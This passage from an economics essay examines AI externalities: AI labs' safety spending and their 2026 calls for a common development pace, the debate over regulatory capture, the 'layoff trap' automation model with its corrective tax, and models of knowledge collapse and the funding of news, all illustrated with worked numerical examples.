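Such a view may be reasonable. The main case implies that spending 1 percent of American GDP, about $290 billion, in a single year would remove only 0.7 percent of the removable risk. If companies have neglected cheap precautions, the first few billion dollars could remove much more risk per dollar. If spending a full year's GDP would remove 99 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best share to spend on a 1 percent risk, with the correction, is about 2 percent of GDP a year. Jones treats the effectiveness of spending as unknown and tries a range of values, so the best share depends mostly on a guess about effectiveness.

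It is also hard to say how much companies already spend on safety. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks, but gives no figure. Any figure would depend on what the company counted as safety. Research on whether models deceive their makers clearly belongs in Jones's category. Protecting a model from thieves makes the public safer but also protects the company's property, and stopping a chatbot from insulting customers is mostly ordinary product work. A company that counted all three could report a large safety budget while spending little on preventing a catastrophe.

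### The 2026 calls for a common pace

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon more than 1,200. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes each company and country as under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" its progress. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, but they don't ask for a slowdown now. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

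The single-winner example with five firms shows why a firm might want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. If one firm cuts the share it puts into speed from 20 to 5 percent and the others don't react, the value of AGI to that firm falls from −24 to −32, because it is less likely to win and the others are as dangerous as before. If a law makes all five cut to 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls to 5 percent and the value to each firm rises to 9. In the UChicago Harris article, Bueno de Mesquita similarly concludes that firms may support common rules not only out of public spirit but also because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

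Company leaders became more explicit in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). A few days later, Amodei called for AI capabilities to advance more slowly. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

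On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its measures as mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, and government power to block training or releases. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

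The US government can already delay some releases. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But a national law binds only some of the firms in an international race. In the example, if a law binds three of the five firms, the other two can carry on as before. This is why the employees call for an international effort in their letter.

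David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to serve themselves. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how to regulate it.

The models give this charge some support. If three of the five firms in the example closed and the other two took over their resources, the value of AGI to each survivor would rise from −24 to 12, so the survivors would welcome a rule that drove out their rivals. The public could benefit too, because the chance of catastrophe would fall from 20 to 15 percent. In Polborn's model, however, going from five equally reckless firms to two raises the risk from 4.5 to 6.7 percent when α is 3, so the public would be worse off.

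The details of a rule affect who gains from it. A $20 million audit costs 0.1 percent of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, and 20 percent for one that brings in $100 million. Exempting companies below a certain size would reduce the larger company's advantage. A compulsory wait treats companies more equally, but it doesn't necessarily help those behind to catch up. If every company has to wait 90 days, a leader that was 60 days ahead keeps its 60-day lead.

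## Layoffs and shared knowledge: losses spread over everyone

In the race to AGI, each firm counted only its own share of a possible disaster. People and firms can also ignore losses to others when each loss is too small to notice. A laid-off worker buys a little less from each of hundreds of businesses. A programmer who gets an answer from a chatbot leaves nothing online to help the next person with the same problem.

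### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers are also its customers. Suppose a job pays 100 and AI can do it for 70, so automating it saves the firm 30. Workers spend half their pay on the industry's products, and the laid-off worker finds no other income, so the industry loses 50 in sales. Five firms share those sales equally. The firm that automates saves 30 and loses 10 in sales, so it goes ahead because it is 20 better off. Its four rivals together lose 40, which leaves the industry as a whole 20 worse off. If all five firms automate one job each, each saves 30 but loses 50 in sales.

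In general, the industry's lost sales per automated job are:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Here w is the wage, λ is the share of pay that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. With N firms and a saving of s per job, a firm automates if s is greater than ℓ/N, but the industry gains only if s is greater than ℓ. The firm already bears ℓ/N, so the corrective tax charges it for the rest:

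τ* = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

In the example, a tax of 40 per job turns the firm's gain of 20 into a loss of 20, equal to the industry's loss.

A monopolist would bear the whole loss of 50 and keep the worker. With two firms, each bears 25, and both automate. Competition therefore makes the problem worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which each further job is harder to automate. The AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their pay in the industry, and 30 percent of lost pay is recovered. When there are very many firms, they automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their joint profit.

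Other policies are less effective in this model. A universal basic income adds the same amount to sales whether or not a firm automates, so automating still pays 20 more. A 25 percent tax on profits reduces that gain to 15 but doesn't eliminate it. The firms could all promise to limit automation, but each would earn more by breaking the promise. According to the March 2026 abstract, "only" an automation tax can correct the problem. A revised abstract, which the blog Unpopular Front reproduces, omits "only".

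### Harm that works through prices

The model assumes that AI does exactly the work the person did, so the industry produces as much as before. When spending falls by 50, prices fall until everything sells. The firms lose 50, and buyers pay 50 less for the same goods.

Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a harm that works through prices. They often don't count it as inefficient, because one side gains what the other loses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call the industry's loss a deadweight loss, meaning that no one else gains what is lost. But they add up profits and money wages, which leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices.

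The next table includes that gain but leaves out the value of the worker's free time. The calculation assumes that the AI's price equals the cost of the resources it uses.

| Effect of automating one job | Worker stays idle | Worker moves to a job that pays and produces 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages | +30 | +30 |
| Firms' lost sales | −50 | 0 |
| Buyers' gain from lower prices | +50 | 0 |
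| Worker's lost pay | −100 | 0 |
| Total | −70 | +30 |

The lost sales cancel out. The remaining loss in the first column is real waste, because society spends 70 on AI to do work that an idle person could have done. Taxing automation may well be justified when displaced workers stay unemployed, but the right rate would depend on the work they no longer do, not on the sales their employers' rivals lose. A tax of 40, set as if the first column applied, would block a gain of 30 in the second.

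Falling demand causes real losses when prices can't adjust. If a restaurant keeps its prices and half its tables stand empty, the meals it could have served are lost, and no one else gets them. Price changes can also be inefficient when people can't borrow or insure themselves. Bayraktar (2026) cautions in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* that showing this takes a separate welfare analysis.

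*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region's law offices, architects and accountants, which compete with a generic AI service that keeps prices, adjusted for quality, fixed. A firm can either keep a team of specialists, which costs the same however many clients the firm has, or pay for AI by use.

Suppose each firm has $100 in local sales. It keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales with a team, which costs $40, and 45 cents with AI alone. The team spends half its pay locally, so if every firm replaces its team with AI, local sales per firm fall from $100 to $80.

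| What the other firms do | Sales per firm | Profit with a team | Profit with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their teams | 100 | 50 | 45 |
| Automate | 80 | 32 | 36 |

Each firm earns the most by doing what the others do, so the same region can settle in either row. Every firm earns 50 if they all keep their teams and 36 if they all cut them. Firms can get trapped at 36 because one that rebuilt its team alone would drop to 32. Banerjee and Wang find that falling wages and local ownership of firms don't rule out this trap.

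This changes the remedy. In the layoff trap, firms want to automate regardless of what their rivals do, so the tax has to last as long as displaced workers remain financially worse off. Here, a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with teams can move the region back to the better outcome, which then lasts without further payments. But rebuilding teams costs money, and Banerjee and Wang conclude that if too few survive, it is better to let automation continue. They count only the region's own workers and firm owners, although some of the money that leaves the region will become sales elsewhere.

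### New jobs, lower prices and owners' spending

New jobs for displaced workers reduce the layoff problem and can reverse it. In the first example, if displaced workers recover 40 percent of their pay, lost sales fall from 50 to 30 and the industry breaks even. If they recover all of it, there is nothing to correct. If they move to better-paid work, firms automate too little, because most of the extra spending goes to each firm's rivals, and the tax should become a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think full recovery is unlikely, since workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

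Other economists assume the opposite. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), the labour market clears, so AI takes over tasks without reducing the number of people in work. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that wages can rise while workers' share of total income falls. In such models, workers may object to how the gains are divided, but the loss of spending that drives the layoff trap doesn't occur.

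Cheaper products help buyers and also tempt firms to use AI. Suppose five firms each sell 100 of goods, and one uses AI to produce 10 percent more. If the industry's total sales stay at 500, that firm's sales rise to about 108. If all five do this, each is back at 100, and buyers get 10 percent more goods for the same money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the hope of taking sales from rivals widens the gap between what firms do and what would maximise their joint profit. They concede that their measure understates how much more people can buy.

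Falling wages would also slow automation, but at the workers' expense. If the wage dropped from 100 to 70, firms would save nothing by replacing people with AI and would stop doing so, but everyone still employed would earn 30 less.

Of the worker's 100, the firm keeps 30 and the AI supplier receives 70. In the basic model, neither spends any of it on the industry's products. If the firms' owners spend half their profits there, each firm still automates, and the industry's loss grows from 20 to 40 because owners cut back as their profits fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that owners' spending makes each firm bear more of the loss, but not all of it. If the AI supplier's staff and shareholders also spend half of their 70 there, the lost sales drop to zero, because everyone who receives part of the worker's 100 then spends the same share of it on the industry's products as the worker did.

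So the trap depends on the gains going to people who save much more than workers do, or who spend their money elsewhere. It also depends on nobody offsetting the lost spending, as a central bank might by cutting interest rates. Similarly, in Bayraktar's simulations, automation lowers consumption when few people own the gains and workers lose skills, and raises it when productivity grows faster and ownership is broad. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between these outcomes.

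### Evidence on jobs and spending

The payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would decide to do the same within a year. The economist Sahm (2026), in *Jack Dorsey Is Wrong, Pro-Worker AI Is Possible*, replied that Block isn't representative of tens of millions of American businesses. Companies may also prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

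National figures show much less change. Fortune (2026) quotes the Yale Budget Lab's finding in April that the American labour market "largely reflects stability". It also reports a Stanford study which found that, since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, employment had fallen by 16 percent, relative to others, among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The same researchers found that entry-level jobs grew where AI assists workers instead of replacing them. A fall confined to young workers affects their careers and the later supply of people who can check AI's work, but it is probably too small to noticeably reduce national spending.

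The layoff trap model predicts that profits fall across an industry as its firms lay people off. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for this pattern in customer support, software services and banks' back offices. They do not estimate how much spending AI layoffs have removed so far, and they describe their contribution as identifying a vulnerability rather than "diagnosing an active crisis".

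Setting a tax would require that estimate. The authorities can use payroll and purchasing records to learn roughly how many jobs a firm has automated, but the tax rate also depends on how much of their lost pay the workers recover, which may take years to observe. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers a further loss, the skills that disappear when firms stop using them. It finds that this loss doesn't change the tax if all firms are alike, because each firm bears the loss of its own skills.

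### Knowledge that nobody is paid to maintain

When a programmer solves a rare fault and posts the solution, strangers benefit for years. Suppose the post takes 20 minutes to write and saves 200 later readers 3 minutes each, or 600 minutes in total. The programmer gains nothing from writing it, but might still do so while asking for help on a public site. A programmer who asks a chatbot in private has no public thread in which to post the solution.

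*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how AI advice can reduce shared knowledge. A good decision takes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a hard case learns about the patient and also adds slightly to what medicine knows, but the doctor's reward comes from treating the patient. If an AI gives good advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and medicine loses the contribution.

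General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the stock of it, measured by how precisely people can judge the state of the world, the next period's stock is:

1 / [1/(X + contributions) + Σ²]

Σ² measures how fast the world changes. If it is 0.25 and people contribute 2 each period, a stock of knowledge of 2 stays constant, since 1/(1/(2 + 2) + 0.25) = 2. If AI halves contributions to 1, the stock gradually falls to about 1.56.

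Whether the stock of general knowledge, X, falls further depends on how people respond. General knowledge makes effort more useful. For example, symptoms mean little to someone who doesn't understand the disease. So as the stock shrinks, people make less effort, and it shrinks again. Let ε be the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1 percent. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2).

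Suppose a small stock of general knowledge falls to a tenth of its size, so that maintaining it takes a hundredth of the earlier effort. If ε is 2, people still make a tenth of their earlier effort, and the stock recovers. If ε is 6, they make only a thousandth, and the stock shrinks towards zero. The threshold is an ε of 4, above which a society can fall into what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, where the AI's advice about particular cases is excellent but useless because nobody has the general knowledge to apply it. More accurate AI makes collapse easier to trigger, and beyond a certain accuracy collapse happens whatever the starting stock.

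*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper for often leaving out this condition. An ε above 4 means that effort responds very strongly, and Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate ε for any profession. They note that compulsory training makes effort less elastic in medicine. When ε is below 4, the stock of shared knowledge doesn't collapse suddenly, but it still declines as AI improves, and in the model very accurate AI eventually does more harm than good.

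Acemoglu and colleagues propose making the AI's advice less accurate on purpose. A regulator would first suspend the advice until the stock of shared knowledge had recovered, then allow it up to a permanent limit on accuracy. This policy would do more harm in practice than it does in the paper, because they judge policies by average welfare over an endless future. A temporary suspension doesn't lower that average, however many patients receive worse treatment while it lasts.

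The limit would also be hard to set. When people share knowledge very widely, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the level that causes collapse, and for any ε above 4 that fraction is more than 80 percent. A regulator would have to set the limit close to the collapse level, which nobody has measured. Better sharing of what people learn is a safer policy, since it always raises welfare in the model.

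AI systems already produce new proofs in mathematics, but the basic version assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a steady flow of knowledge from AI prevents the stock from reaching zero, although more accurate advice still lowers it. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's people are all identical and belong to separate generations, with no elders who pass on what they know. If some people keep learning and teaching regardless of the reward, their contributions set a minimum for the stock. In the example, permanent contributions at a quarter of the original level would keep the stock at 1.19, or 59 percent of its starting level.

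*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes people worse informed about at least one subject.

### Who pays for the news

Newspapers and specialist websites are paid for adding to shared knowledge indirectly, through advertisements shown to visitors. Suppose an investigation costs 100 and brings in 120 from visits. If AI summaries divert 30 percent of the visits, it brings in only 84, so the publisher drops it and the AI has nothing to summarise. The diverted advertising money is a transfer from the publisher to the AI company, but nobody's gain offsets what all readers lose when the investigation isn't done.

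Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model this for a whole economy. Producers publish more when visits are frequent, new information is valuable and the cost of finding it is low. Existing information makes new information easier to find, up to a point, so here too the stock can feed its own decline. Solving their equation with the numbers they chose to draw their graphs (which are not estimates) gives:

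| Share of reading time that bypasses producers | Long-run stock of information | Starting stock below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 51% | 0 | Collapses from any level |

The last loss is hard to predict from the early ones. The early losses may even be worth accepting, because AI also helps people find and use existing knowledge. If the stock of knowledge falls from 6.2 to 5.0 but each person can use 40 percent more of it, people are better informed than before. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet accept that the net effect could be positive or negative.

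False information makes the balance worse. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, publishers print only the truth if half of readers can recognise lies and a lie costs half as much to produce as the truth. If a lie costs only 40 percent as much, the same formula implies that 56 percent of new information is false. They expect AI to lower the cost of producing lies, and think it will probably also make lies harder to spot.

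AI companies need fresh information, so they might pay for it. In the investigation example, a payment of 16 would be enough, and a single AI company that valued the investigation at 50 would pay it. Five companies that each valued it at 10 would not, unless they could agree to share the cost, because each could use the story if another paid. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet similarly suggest that a monopolist might protect its sources while competing AI companies exhausted them. Copyright law could solve this problem by requiring every company to pay. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the model extends his 1980 paper with Sanford Grossman, in which they argued that nobody would pay to collect information if market prices already reflected all of it.

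### Evidence on shared knowledge

The best evidence of decline comes from sites that volunteers write. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and co-authors, which found that activity fell on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, as people took their questions to AI. A 2025 study by Lyu and co-authors found that people did less reading and writing of Wikipedia articles on subjects where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This difference between subjects makes it more likely that AI caused the fall, since a general loss of interest in Wikipedia would affect all subjects.

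However, the number of posts is a poor measure of how much knowledge has been lost. The shared stock loses almost nothing if people only ask chatbots questions that a site had already answered many times, but it loses a lot if they also stop posting new problems. A subsidy for each post would not solve this problem, because it would reward the posts that are easiest to write, and AI can write thousands of those.

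News aggregators such as Google News divert some readers from publishers, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite studies from 2020 and 2021 in which aggregators also increased demand for news and could send publishers more visits. AI answers are likely to send fewer visits because they combine several sources and often obscure where a fact came from. Many publishers have closed or shrunk in recent years, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet do not estimate how much of this is due to AI. They also say researchers still need to measure the share of advertising revenue that intermediaries take.

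Studies of individual users reach different conclusions partly because some measure performance with the AI and others measure what people retain from the work, so the same person could show both a gain and a loss. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant made customer service agents more productive, with the largest gains among the less experienced. Kosmyna and co-authors (2025) found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments, and that their essays resembled one another more.

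Neither study could detect a knowledge collapse, because each compares people who use AI with people who don't, and both groups still draw on the same textbooks, websites and newspapers. If those shared sources declined, both groups would do worse, and the difference between them might not change.
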